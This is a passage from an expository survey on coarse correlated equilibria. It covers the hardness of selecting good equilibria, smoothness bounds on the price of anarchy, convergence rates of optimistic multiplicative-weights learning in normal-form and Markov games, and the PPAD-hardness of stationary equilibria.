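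Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, so the best CCE is at least as good as the best Nash equilibrium, and the worst CCE is no better than the worst Nash equilibrium. How much the players gain or lose by accepting a CCE depends on whether they can choose which one. If the game is small enough to write out as a table, they can use a linear program to find the CCE with the highest total payoff. In the travellers' game, that CCE gives each player 1. Finding the best Nash equilibrium is NP-hard even for two players with explicit payoff tables, as Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989.

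In large games, however, finding a CCE with a higher total payoff than the worst CCE can be NP-hard. Barman and Ligett (2015) proved this in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* for succinct games, which have a short description from which a program can compute any payoff. A congestion game is an example, since a list of roads and delays determines everybody's travel time. MWU still finds an approximate CCE efficiently in such games.

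Their proof starts from an $n$-player succinct game in which it is NP-hard to tell whether any joint action has a total payoff of at least $W$. Each player receives one extra action, Exit, and the payoffs change:

- If nobody exits, the players share the original total equally.
- If exactly one player exits, that player gets $W/n$ and the others get nothing.
- If two or more exit, each of them gets $\kappa/n$ and the others get nothing. Here $\kappa$ is at least $W/n$ and less than $W$.

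Everyone exiting is an equilibrium with a total payoff of $\kappa$, because no player gains by coming back alone. No CCE has a lower total, because each player can secure $\kappa/n$ by committing to Exit. If some original joint action has a total of at least $W$, the best such action is also an equilibrium, and its total is higher than $\kappa$.

For the converse, suppose a CCE has a total above $\kappa$. Outcomes in which somebody exits have a total of at most $\kappa$, so the CCE must sometimes use original joint actions. Committing to Exit never hurts a player when somebody is exiting anyway, so in a CCE it must not help on average when nobody exits, where it would bring the player $W/n$. Each player must therefore average at least $W/n$ from the original joint actions in the CCE. Their average total is then at least $W$, so one of them reaches $W$. Finding a better-than-worst CCE would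 therefore solve the original hard problem. With ten players, $W = 8$ and $\kappa = 0.8$, the worst CCE has a total of 0.8, and no efficient method can tell whether another has a total ten times as large, unless P equals NP.

The result also holds for CE, for sufficiently accurate approximate equilibria (under randomised reductions), and for the aim of raising the lowest payoff. It holds even in potential games, where finding a Nash equilibrium is often easier than usual. But Barman and Ligett also show how to efficiently compute an approximate CE with close to the best total payoff in aggregative games, where each player's payoff depends on the others' actions only through a summary of them. Their algorithm repeatedly looks for the joint action that maximises total payoff minus a penalty for increasing the gain from deviations that players already regret not making.

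Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024), in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, asked how many rounds of learning it takes to reach a good CCE in a two-player game with $n$ actions each. After $T$ rounds, the average joint play is a mixture of $T$ product distributions, which they call $T$-sparse. With $T = 1$, the problem is to find the best Nash equilibrium. With $T = n$, it is easy, because any joint distribution is a mixture of at most $n$ products, one for each row, with the column drawn from its distribution given that row. One can therefore solve the linear program for the CCE and split the solution into these products.

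For any constant $\delta > 0$, finding a nearly best CCE that mixes only $n^{1-\delta}$ products is NP-hard when the allowed errors shrink like a power of $1/n$. The proof extends Gilboa and Zemel's and relies on the NP-hardness of even roughly approximating the largest clique in a graph, a set of points all joined to one another. It follows that learners limited to polynomial-time computation need about $n$ rounds to reach a nearly best CCE, even if they know the whole game and coordinate every move. For some constant error, finding such a CCE takes time $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ even when it mixes only a constant number of products, if the planted clique conjecture holds. That conjecture concerns finding a large clique hidden in a random graph.

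These barriers are less severe than they may sound, because the theorems only rule out finding a good CCE in very few rounds. With 100 actions, $n$ rounds is 100, far fewer than MWU needs to get within 1% of any CCE, good or not. The theorems don't rule out finding a good CCE with more rounds or with the linear program.

### When any CCE is good enough

Players don't need to choose among CCEs if all of them are acceptable. The price of anarchy measures how bad the worst equilibrium is, as the ratio of its total cost to the lowest possible total cost. In 2008 Blum, MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi, Katrina Ligett and Aaron Roth showed that, in several families of games, price-of-anarchy bounds for Nash equilibria also hold for players who keep their regret low. In 2009 Tim Roughgarden explained that many of the proofs for Nash equilibria used only one inequality, which he called smoothness, and that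 this inequality also gives the bounds for low-regret players.

Let $C_i(a)$ be player $i$'s cost under the joint action $a$, let $C(a)$ be the sum of all costs, and let $a^*$ be the joint action with the lowest total. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth, with $\mu < 1$, if for every joint action $a$

$$\sum_i C_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C(a^*) + \mu\, C(a).$$

The left side adds up what each player would pay by switching alone to their part of $a^*$. For any CCE $\sigma$, the proof takes two lines:

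$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\, C(a) &\le \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\, C_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}) \\
&\le \lambda\, C(a^*) + \mu\, \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\, C(a).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line follows from summing the CCE condition for the fixed action $a_i^*$ over the players, and the second follows from smoothness. Rearranging gives an expected total cost of at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the minimum. This derivation doesn't assume that the players act independently. In an ε-approximate CCE with $m$ players, the bound increases by $m\varepsilon/(1-\mu)$.

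Consider drivers who each choose a route, where the delay on a road equals the number of drivers on it. Suppose a road carries $z$ drivers under $a$ and $y$ under $a^*$. Each of the $y$ drivers who switched to it alone would face a delay of at most $z+1$, and for whole numbers

$$y(z+1) \le \tfrac{5}{3}\,y^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\,z^2.$$

Adding this up over all roads shows that the game is $(5/3, 1/3)$-smooth, so the total delay in any CCE is at most 5/2 times the minimum.

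Nash equilibria can be just as bad. George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias gave a 2005 example with three drivers and six roads, $g_1, g_2, g_3$ and $h_1, h_2, h_3$. Driver $i$ can take the short route $g_i, h_i$, or a long route over the other two $h$ roads and the next $g$ road, with $g_1$ following $g_3$. If all three take their short routes, each has a delay of 2, for a total of 6. If all three take their long routes, each $h$ road carries two drivers and each $g$ road carries one, so each driver has a delay of 5 and the total is 15. A driver who switched alone to the short route would share $h_i$ with two others and $g_i$ with one, and would still have a delay of 5. The long routes are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and a CCE in this class of games has no worse guarantee than a Nash equilibrium. For a 0.01-approximate CCE, the upper bound on the total delay in this example rises from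 15 to 15.045.

Smoothness helps only where the inequality holds with good constants, and Barman and Ligett's games with the Exit action show how bad the ratio can be where it doesn't. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) connects the two results by showing that the best bound provable by smoothness for a game matches the worst case over a set of distributions somewhat larger than the set of CCEs. In a Markov game, the inequality must hold for whole policies, because a deviation also changes which states come next.

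### Where the marginals are still a Nash equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, the marginals of a CCE form a Nash equilibrium. Yang Cai, Ozan Candogan, Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou (2016) extended this to zero-sum polymatrix games, which can have any number of players. Each player is a node in a network and plays a two-player game with every neighbour, using the same action in all of them. A player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs in these games. All players' payoffs add up to zero for every joint action, but the individual two-player games don't have to be zero-sum.

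Let $\sigma$ be an ε-approximate CCE with $m$ players, and let $x$ be the product of its marginals. A player who commits to an action $a'$ gets a sum of payoffs that each depend on one neighbour, so only the neighbours' marginals matter and any correlation between them drops out. Therefore

$$\sum_{i} \max_{a'} u_i(a', x_{-i}) = \sum_{i} \max_{a'} u_i(a', \sigma_{-i}) \le \sum_{i} u_i(\sigma) + m\varepsilon = m\varepsilon.$$

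Under $x$ the payoffs also add up to zero, so the players' gains from deviating total at most $m\varepsilon$. Since none of these gains is negative, no single player can gain more than $m\varepsilon$. For two players, this is the familiar bound of $2\varepsilon$.

Both assumptions are necessary. Any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a third player who has no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two's. That payoff depends jointly on the other two players' actions, so the game isn't polymatrix, and its Nash equilibria are as hard to find as those of the original game.

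Kalogiannis and Panageas, in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023), proved the Markov version, which also requires that a single player control the transitions in each state, though that player can differ between states. A deviating player's rewards then depend on each neighbour separately, and the transitions depend on one player's action, so once again only the marginals affect the deviating player's expected payoff. The values add up to zero as before, and the marginals of an ε-approximate Markov CCE are an $m\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium. With ten players, a Nash equilibrium of a given accuracy therefore requires a CCE ten times as accurate, which takes MWU a hundred times as many rounds.

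The extra condition matters because transitions can couple two players' actions even when rewards don't. Kalogiannis and Panageas prove this with a three-state game, but a two-step game shows the problem. In the first step, players 1 and 2 each choose Take, which earns 1/20, or Pass, which earns nothing. If both take, each loses 1/2 in the next state. A third player, who has no choices, receives the opposite of their total reward, so the rewards are zero-sum and polymatrix. If a mediator tosses a coin to decide which player takes and which passes, each averages 1/40. Committing to Take would average −1/5 and committing to Pass would average 0, so this is a CCE. If the players instead follow its marginals independently, each takes with probability 1/2. Both then take a quarter of the time, and each averages −1/10. Either player would get 0 by passing, so the marginals are not a Nash equilibrium.

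The theorem also requires a Markov policy, so V-learning's output doesn't qualify. Kalogiannis and Panageas leave open whether the result extends to history-dependent policies.

### CCE solvers in game-playing systems

Regret minimisation has produced strong programs for some games with more than two players. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, after training by self-play with a form of regret minimisation. In a six-player game, such training at best brings the average joint play towards a CCE. Pluribus occupied one seat and could not share a signal with its opponents, so in effect it played one player's marginal of that average. In 2020 Jonathan Gray, Adam Lerer, Anton Bakhtin and Brown used regret matching to choose moves in a version of Diplomacy without negotiation. Diplomacy is a seven-player game of shifting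 alliances, and their program ranked in the top 2% of human players on a popular website. Both results are evidence only about those particular games, because no theorem guarantees that one player's marginal will do well against opponents outside the CCE.

Luke Marris and colleagues at DeepMind made the equilibrium itself part of the training method in 2021. Their algorithm, JPSRO (Joint Policy-Space Response Oracles), builds up a small collection of policies for each player:

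1. Simulate all combinations of the policies collected so far and enter the average payoffs in a table.
2. Find a CE or CCE of this table.
3. Train a new policy for each player that does as well as possible against the others' part of the equilibrium. For a CE, train one for each policy that the mediator might recommend.
4. Add the new policies and repeat until none of them earns more than the equilibrium does.

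If the training in step 3 finds true best responses, the final distribution is an equilibrium of the full game. The tables stay small enough for an exact solver. Three players with 20 policies each give 8,000 cells and only 60 deviation inequalities for a CCE. Marris and colleagues dealt with the selection problem by choosing the equilibrium that spreads its probability most evenly, measured by one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Exactly one equilibrium maximises this measure, so the solver's answer doesn't depend on where it starts. Spreading the probability also exposes each new policy to a variety of opponents, but it doesn't favour equilibria with high payoffs. They reported convergence in several small games, including three-player Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker.

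The more recent *Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) trains neural networks to maximise the players' total payoff while keeping each player's regret below a tolerance. During training, one network (the critic) sees all observations and actions and estimates what a player would have gained by switching to each alternative action, which avoids replaying the game for every alternative. The penalty on a player's regret rises while the regret exceeds the tolerance and falls when it is below. For an initial period there is no penalty, because players can't regret actions they have never tried. Lee and colleagues tested the method on matrix games, simple simulated environments and Harvest, where players who gather too much destroy a shared resource. They report better sustainability and fairness than strong existing methods.

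Lee and colleagues aim for a CE, but their regret measure is stricter than the CE condition. It is computed separately for each joint action and counts only the gains from switching, without subtracting what the same switch would lose at other joint actions. In Shapley's game, the six-cell distribution is an exact CE, yet in every cell one player has lost and could have won with a different action, so each player's measured regret is 1/2. The measure is zero only if every joint action in use is a Nash equilibrium by itself. This works well in the travellers' game, where (A, A) and (C, C) pass and both dominated outcomes fail. With a small tolerance, though, it would exclude the correlation that makes a CE valuable in Shapley's game.

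The trained policies also act on each player's own observations, without a common random signal. They can coordinate only through what the players observe and through biases they learned together, so the method needs no mediator but can't reach every CE that a mediator could implement.

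## Faster convergence, from 1/√T to nearly 1/T (2015 to 2026)

Plain MWU needs a hundred times as many rounds to become ten times as accurate. Since 2015, researchers have found learning rules that need only about ten times as many. These guarantees hold when all players use the same kind of rule and see their exact expected payoffs.

### Why payoffs in a game are predictable

Suppose a fair coin decides each round which of two actions pays 1, while the other pays 0. Every learning rule earns 1/2 per round on average. After 10,000 rounds, the luckier action will have, on average, about 40 more wins than the learner. Regret of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable here because past rounds carry no information about the next one.

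In a game, an action's expected payoff changes only when the opponents change their strategies, and MWU changes strategies slowly. A lemma in *Beyond Time-Average Convergence* (Piliouras, Sim and Skoulakis, 2021) implies that if the numbers multiplied by $\eta$ in the exponent span a range of $B$, one update changes a player's probabilities by at most $\eta B$ in total. With two players, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.04, no action's expected payoff changes by more than 0.02 from one round to the next. The latest payoffs are therefore a good forecast of the next ones.

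### Optimistic MWU

Optimistic MWU counts the latest payoff vector twice, the second time as a forecast:

$$x_{t+1}(a) \propto x_t(a)\, e^{\eta\,(2u_t(a) - u_{t-1}(a))}, \qquad u_0 = 0.$$

Subtracting $u_{t-1}$ removes the previous round's forecast, so the total exponent is $\eta$ times the sum of all past payoffs, with the latest counted twice. In the earlier example from Shapley's game, where the row player starts with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and $\eta = 1$, plain MWU raises the probability of row 1 to 0.562 after one round, while optimistic MWU raises it to 0.622.

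Vasilis Syrgkanis, Alekh Agarwal, Haipeng Luo and Robert Schapire showed in 2015 that the regret of such rules depends on how much the payoffs change. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, prove a version that holds for $\eta \le 1/8$:

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\ln A}{\eta} + \frac{2\eta}{3}\, D - \frac{\eta}{3}\, V, \qquad D = \sum_{t} \mathrm{Var}_{x_t}(u_t - u_{t-1}), \quad V = \sum_{t} \mathrm{Var}_{x_t}(u_{t-1}).$$

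Here $\mathrm{Var}_{x_t}$ is the variance across the player's actions, weighted by the current strategy. $D$ measures how much the payoffs change between rounds, and $V$ measures how much they differ between actions.

Dropping the negative term already gives a faster rate. The numbers in the exponent of the update span a range of at most 3, so each player's probabilities change by at most $3\eta$ per round. With $m$ players, an action's payoff then changes by at most $\tfrac32 (m-1)\eta$, and $D$ is at most $\tfrac94 (m-1)^2\eta^2 T$, apart from a negligible term for the first round. The bound becomes

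$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\ln A}{\eta} + \frac{3}{2}(m-1)^2 \eta^3 T.$$

The second term was $\eta T/8$ for plain MWU. Because it now contains $\eta^3$, the step size can be much larger, of order $T^{-1/4}$. The regret is then of order $T^{1/4}$ and the average regret of order $T^{-3/4}$. Choosing the best step size gives the number of rounds for an ε-approximate CCE:

$$T \approx \frac{2.42\,(m-1)^{2/3} \ln A}{\varepsilon^{4/3}}.$$

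For two players with 100 actions each and ε = 0.01, optimistic MWU needs about 5,200 rounds with a step size of 0.119, compared with 23,026 for plain MWU. The advantage shrinks as players are added, because more opponents can change their strategies at once. With ten players and ten actions each, optimistic MWU needs about 11,200 rounds and plain MWU needs 11,513.

### From $T^{1/4}$ to a logarithm

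If $D \le V/2 + B$ for some number $B$, the term $-\eta V/3$ cancels the contribution of $V/2$, and the regret is at most $\ln A/\eta + \tfrac23 \eta B$. This bound does not grow with $T$ unless $B$ or the step size $\eta$ depends on $T$.

Slow payoff changes meet this condition. If payoffs oscillate with a period of nine rounds or more, $D$ is less than half of $V$. Dagan and colleagues calculate that, to leading order, a small oscillation lowers the regret of optimistic MWU if its period is longer than six rounds and raises it if the period is shorter, because the forecast is then out of step with the payoffs.

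In 2021 Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich showed that when all players use optimistic MWU with a small step size, any fast oscillation in the payoffs must be tiny. They looked at differences between successive payoffs, then differences between those differences, and so on. Each further order of differences is smaller by a factor of about $m\eta$. But a fast oscillation has differences of every order that are at least as large as the oscillation itself. After about $\log T$ orders, the differences are below $1/T$, so any fast oscillation must be roughly that small too, and its total effect over $T$ rounds is negligible. Their regret bound is of order $m \ln A \ln^4 T$. The previous best, by Xi Chen and Binghui Peng in 2020, was of order $T^{1/6}$ and covered only two players.

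Clairvoyant MWU, also from 2021, replaces the forecast with the next round's actual payoffs:

$$x_{t+1}(a) \propto x_t(a)\, e^{\eta\, u_{t+1}(a)}.$$

With perfect foresight the regret is at most $\ln A/\eta$, with no second term. But $u_{t+1}$ depends on the opponents' next strategies, which depend on $u_{t+1}$, so the players must solve for all the new strategies together. Piliouras and colleagues show that for $\eta = 1/(2m)$ the players can start from any guess and apply the formula repeatedly, and each application at least halves the error.

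The players can do this without revealing their payoffs by announcing trial strategies in blocks of about $\log_2 T$ rounds. Only one round in each block counts towards the average, and the regret over these rounds is at most $2m\ln A + 10$. Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina (2025) point out in *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* that the method fails if one player starts a block early or late, and that it offers no protection against an opponent who ignores the rule.

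### When one player does too well

Syrgkanis and his co-authors had already proved that the sum of all players' regrets can stay below a constant. When one player changes its strategy, the others' regret bounds rise but its own falls, and with a small enough step size these effects cancel. A bound on the sum doesn't limit each player's regret, because regret can be negative. In the travellers' game, players who always travel together, by B in half the rounds and by D in the other half, have a regret of −1/6 per round. A regret of −1,000 for one player can offset a regret of 1,000 for another, but the quality of the approximate CCE depends on the largest regret.

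Soleymani and colleagues reduce a player's step size when the player is doing too well. The player runs optimistic MWU with a fixed step size as long as the best action's regret is above a threshold of order $-\ln A$. Below that threshold, the player finds a smaller step size by solving a one-variable optimisation problem. Each player's regret is then of order $m\ln^2 A \ln T$. A 2022 method by Gabriele Farina and colleagues had also achieved $\ln T$ growth, but with a factor of $A$ in place of $\ln^2 A$. With 100 actions, these factors are 100 and about 21. In *Cautious Optimism* (2025), Soleymani and the same two colleagues extended the idea to a broad family of learning rules, and each player may use a different rule from that family.

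### Regret that stops growing

Several results in 2026 removed the dependence of regret on $T$. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (2026) gives a bound of order $m^{21}\ln^4 A$, and *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) reduces it to $m^3 \ln^2 A$. Both methods forecast from trends over many past rounds, using more rounds as the number of players grows.

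Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, need only the latest round. Their rule is a form of regret-matching. It records each action's total advantage $U(a)$, which is how much more the action would have earned than the player did, and its advantage $\hat u(a)$ in the latest round. With $c = 2 + \ln A$ and $\eta = 1/(32\sqrt m)$, the next strategy is

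$$x(a) \propto w(\eta\, U(a))\,\big(1 + 4\eta\, \hat u(a)\big), \qquad w(z) = \begin{cases} (1 + z/c)^{c-2} & z \ge 0, \\ (1 - z/c)^{-c} & z < 0. \end{cases}$$

Each player's regret is at most $96\sqrt m\,(2 + \ln A)$, however long play lasts. The bound grows only as $\sqrt m$ because the proof measures movement by the square roots of the probabilities. With this measure, the squared distances of separate players add up, which saves a factor of $m$ compared with the usual argument.

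Optimistic MWU itself also has lower regret than its first analyses showed. Junsoo Ha proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt m \ln A \ln T$ in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026), then showed in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) that the regret stays below a constant if the fixed step size is small enough. The proof doesn't show how large that constant is.

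Dagan and colleagues found that how regret grows with $A$ depends on the number of players. With two players, regret can stay of order $A\ln A$. With three, in some games, some player's regret reaches $2^{\Omega(A)}$ for any small fixed step size, and it grows in proportion to $T$ unless the step size is exponentially small in $A$. In these games, chains of actions turn a slow oscillation into faster and faster ones, until two players cycle with a period of four rounds and the third player's forecasts are always out of phase with the cycle.

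Piliouras and colleagues note that no rule in which players see only their own payoffs can converge faster than order $1/T$. Further improvements in normal-form games can therefore only be to the constants and the dependence on game size.

### When the better rate pays off

The constants matter a great deal. The table gives the guaranteed number of rounds for two players with 100 actions each.

| Rule | Rounds | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.000001 |
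|---|---|---|---|---|
| MWU | $\ln A/(2\varepsilon^2)$ | 23,026 | 2.3 million | 2.3 trillion |
| Optimistic MWU, $T^{-3/4}$ bound | $2.42\,(m-1)^{2/3}\ln A/\varepsilon^{4/3}$ | 5,200 | 112,000 | 1.1 billion |
| Clairvoyant MWU | $(2m\ln A + 10)\lceil\log_2 T\rceil/\varepsilon$ | 45,500 | 568,000 | 853 million |
| Optimistic MWU, $\ln T/T$ bound of Dagan and colleagues | $8704\sqrt m \ln A \ln T/\varepsilon$ | 105 million | 1.2 billion | 1.6 trillion |
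| Soleymani and Piliouras | $96\sqrt m\,(2+\ln A)/\varepsilon$ | 89,700 | 897,000 | 897 million |

At 1% accuracy, only the oldest and simplest optimistic bound beats plain MWU. Soleymani and Piliouras's rule overtakes plain MWU when ε falls below about 0.0026, and overtakes the $T^{-3/4}$ bound only below about 0.000002. A linear program is the better tool for a game of this size well before ε gets that small. With ten players and ten actions each, Soleymani and Piliouras's rule needs about 131,000 rounds for 1% accuracy, more than ten times as many as MWU needs.

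These numbers are guarantees, and actual play may converge much sooner. The second and fourth rows are for the same algorithm with different step sizes, so the huge difference between them at 1% accuracy comes from the proofs and from the small step size that the later proof requires.

### Markov games, where the payoffs move too

The payoffs of a stage game at step $h$ include the values of the states at step $h+1$. If the players learn all steps at once, those values change during learning, so the payoffs at step $h$ can change even when the opponents keep their strategies at that step fixed.

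Most methods limit this movement with the step size from V-learning, $\alpha_t = (H+1)/(H+t)$. A value estimate then changes by at most $H\alpha_t$ in round $t$, and the squares of these changes have a finite sum. In 2022 Runyu Zhang and colleagues combined this step size with an optimistic rule and converged to a CCE at the rate $T^{-3/4}$, the same rate Syrgkanis and his co-authors had reached for normal-form games.

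Faster rates were difficult to obtain because regret can be negative. The error that passes from step $h+1$ to step $h$ depends on the largest regret of any player, but the optimistic argument bounds only the sum, which can be small even when one player's regret is large. Two papers in 2024 avoided this problem by aiming for a CE, which is also a CCE. Swap regret is never negative, because one of the allowed replacement rules leaves every action unchanged, so a bound on the sum of the players' swap regrets also bounds each of them. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, obtained a rate of $\ln^2 T/T$. Mao, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *$\widetilde{O}(T^{-1})$ Convergence to (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria...*, obtained $\ln T/T$ with a factor of $A^{5/2}$, which is 100,000 for 100 actions.

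For a CCE, Mao and colleagues update the values only at the end of each stage, and the stages lengthen as in the staged form of V-learning for aggregative games. Within a stage, every stage game is therefore a normal-form game with fixed payoffs, so the 2021 bound for optimistic MWU applies. The stages add another logarithmic factor, which makes the rate $\ln^5 T/T$. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of actions, but Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, put its constant at around $10^8$. They also note that the guarantee begins only after about $10^8 A H^4$ rounds, or $10^{13}$ rounds with ten actions and ten steps.

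Yorulmaz and Basar instead adapt the cautious step size of Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina to the weighted regret that a Markov game requires. Their method gives the regret bound a non-negative form, so the sum limits each player's regret and the values can move in every round. After $T$ rounds, the gap is at most

$$\frac{864\,H^{7/2} m\,\big(\tilde\alpha \ln T + 2\ln A + 2\big)}{T}, \qquad \tilde\alpha = 70\ln^2 A + 2\ln A + 2.$$

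The next table lists the main rates as stated in the papers, leaving out constants and the dependence on the number of players and steps.

| Game | Learning rule | Rate in $T$ | Factor for $A$ actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-form | MWU | $1/\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt{\ln A}$ |
| Normal-form | Optimistic MWU, 2015 | $1/T^{3/4}$ | $\ln A$ |
| Normal-form, two players | Optimistic MWU, 2020 | $1/T^{5/6}$ | $\ln^{5/6} A$ |
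| Normal-form | Optimistic MWU, 2021 | $\ln^4 T/T$ | $\ln A$ |
| Normal-form | Clairvoyant MWU, 2021 | $\ln T/T$ | $\ln A$ |
| Normal-form | Farina and colleagues' method, 2022 | $\ln T/T$ | $A$ |
| Normal-form | Cautious optimistic MWU, 2025 | $\ln T/T$ | $\ln^2 A$ |
| Normal-form | Optimistic MWU, 2026 | $\ln T/T$ | $\ln A$ |
| Normal-form | Abbadi and colleagues | $1/T$ | $\ln^2 A$ |
| Normal-form | Soleymani and Piliouras | $1/T$ | $\ln A$ |
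| Markov | Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | $1/T^{3/4}$ | logarithmic |
| Markov | Cai and colleagues, via a CE | $\ln^2 T/T$ | polynomial |
| Markov | Mao and colleagues, via a CE | $\ln T/T$ | $A^{5/2}$ |
| Markov | Mao and colleagues, CCE | $\ln^5 T/T$ | $\ln A$ |
| Markov | Yorulmaz and Basar | $\ln T/T$ | $\ln^2 A$ |

In Markov games, the constants delay the benefit of the faster rate even longer. For two players with ten actions each, ten steps and ε = 0.01, Yorulmaz and Basar's bound requires about 6 trillion rounds, each of which updates every stage game. Backward induction with plain MWU needs 115 million rounds per stage game. Because backward induction keeps the payoffs of each stage game fixed, any normal-form rule can replace MWU. Soleymani and Piliouras's rule reduces the count to $96H^2\sqrt m\,(2+\ln A)/\varepsilon$, or about 5.8 million rounds per stage game.

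Learning all steps at once is still practical because the players don't have to decide in advance how many rounds to give each step. It may also converge much faster than the bounds guarantee. Mao and colleagues simulated a game with two players, two states and two actions each, and the gap multiplied by $T$ soon levelled off, as it would at a rate of $1/T$. Yorulmaz and Basar saw similar behaviour in nine random games of the same size with two steps. Both tests are far too small to show how the methods depend on the number of actions or steps. Simultaneous learners can provably reach $1/T$ in two-player zero-sum Markov games, but whether they can in general-sum Markov games is open.

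### The price of exact payoffs

All of these rates require every player to see the exact expected payoff of each action against the opponents' current mixed strategies. If players see only payoffs against sampled actions, the payoffs can jump by as much as 1 from round to round even when nobody changes strategy, so $D$ grows in proportion to $T$ at any step size and the optimistic bound falls back to order $\sqrt T$. Cai and colleagues note that $1/\sqrt T$ is the best possible rate when the players must learn the game itself by playing, as in V-learning.

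Computing exact payoffs takes only a matrix multiplication per round with two players, but with ten players and ten actions each, it takes so many lookups that MWU with sampled actions requires less computation.

The fast rates also assume that every player follows the method. Soleymani and Piliouras add a safeguard that lowers the step size if play departs from what their theorem predicts. With this safeguard, the regret against an arbitrary opponent is at most $21\sqrt{T(2+\ln A)}$ plus the earlier constant. For 100 actions, the first term alone is about 36 times the bound for plain MWU.

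Sampling noise also prevented the use of optimism in the first quantum algorithm for CCEs, which Li and colleagues published in 2025. A quantum computer would sample the players' actions, and the noise disrupts the higher-order differences on which the 2021 analysis relies. They sped up the sampled form of MWU instead. For $m$ players with $n$ actions each, their algorithm needs about $m\sqrt n/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ lookups, compared with $mn/\varepsilon^2$ on an ordinary computer, and they prove that no quantum algorithm can improve on the factor $m\sqrt n$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this saves lookups only if $n$ is larger than $1/\varepsilon$. At 1% accuracy, there is no gain with 100 actions and a tenfold gain with 10,000. The number of elementary quantum operations is much higher, about $m^2\sqrt n/\varepsilon^{4.5}$, unless the machine can read a stored sample in one operation.

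## Where coarse correlated equilibria are hard to compute too (2022 to 2026)

The methods described so far find a CCE of a Markov game in polynomial time, but they all return a joint policy that may change from step to step and that requires a new shared random draw in every state the players reach. Some uses need a different kind of policy, such as one that does not depend on the step or one that players can learn without any shared signal. Finding a CCE of these kinds can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

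### Policies without a clock

A discounted Markov game has no last step, and the value of rewards shrinks by a factor of γ per step. The simplest policies are stationary, meaning they use a single distribution over joint actions for each state. A lone agent always has an optimal stationary policy and can compute it efficiently. With several players, a stationary CCE always exists, because a stationary Nash equilibrium does. But Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding one is PPAD-hard, even with two players who take turns, a discount factor of 1/2 and a constant error. Yujia Jin, Vidya Muthukumar and Aaron Sidford published a similar result the same year.

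A two-state game shows the difficulty. Only player 1 moves in state A, and only player 2 moves in state B. The player who moves can stop, which ends the game, or pass, which leads to the other state. Each step halves the value of later rewards. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Stop | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| State A (player 1 moves) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| State B (player 2 moves) | 3.5, 1 | 0, 0.875 |

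Suppose player 1 always stops. Player 2 then gets 0.875 from passing and 1 from stopping, so player 2 stops. But if player 2 always stops, player 1 should pass, since 3.5 one step later is worth 1.75. If player 1 always passes, player 2 should pass too, because collecting 0.875 every other step is worth about 1.17 in total. And if player 2 always passes, player 1 never gets the 3.5 and should stop, which returns us to the first case. The only stationary equilibrium has both players stopping with probability 1/2.

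Only one player's action matters in each state in these games, so the players have nothing to coordinate, and every stationary CCE is in effect a Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues use this to extend the hardness of computing Nash equilibria to stationary CCEs.

The proof by Daskalakis and colleagues builds much larger loops of the same sort. In the example, player 2 copies player 1, and player 1 does the opposite of player 2. Together they act like a circuit whose output must equal its own negation, which only a signal halfway between 0 and 1 satisfies. The proof represents each signal in a circuit by the probability of an action in some state, and builds each logic gate from a few states whose rewards make the players compute it. An equilibrium of the game then gives a consistent set of signals for the whole circuit, and finding such a set is PPAD-hard. The gates would fit together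 easily if each state had its own player. With only two players, two gates might need to give the same player conflicting rewards, so the proof first rewrites the circuit to prevent this.

The hardness result for a constant error applies to perfect CCEs, in which no player can gain more than ε from any starting state. If gains are limited only on average over the starting states, the problem is PPAD-hard for errors of order $1/S$ with $S$ states. It is also PPAD-hard for a constant error if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds, meaning that even satisfying most of a circuit's gates is PPAD-hard. OpenAI's October 2026 theorem may settle that conjecture, but *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), an overview from the same month, still lists the result as conditional.

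### Why a clock removes the obstacle

If the policy may depend on the step, the two-state game has an equilibrium without randomness. Starting in state A, player 1 stops at step 1, player 2 would pass at step 2, player 1 would pass at step 3, player 2 would stop at step 4, and the pattern then repeats. Player 1 stops at step 1 because passing would bring the 3.5 only three steps later, when it is worth 0.44. At step 3 the same payoff is one step away, so passing is better. At step 2, player 2 gets 0.875 by passing and can expect another 0.25 from stopping at step 4, which is more in total than the 1 from stopping at once. At step 4, player 2 stops because player 1 would stop next.

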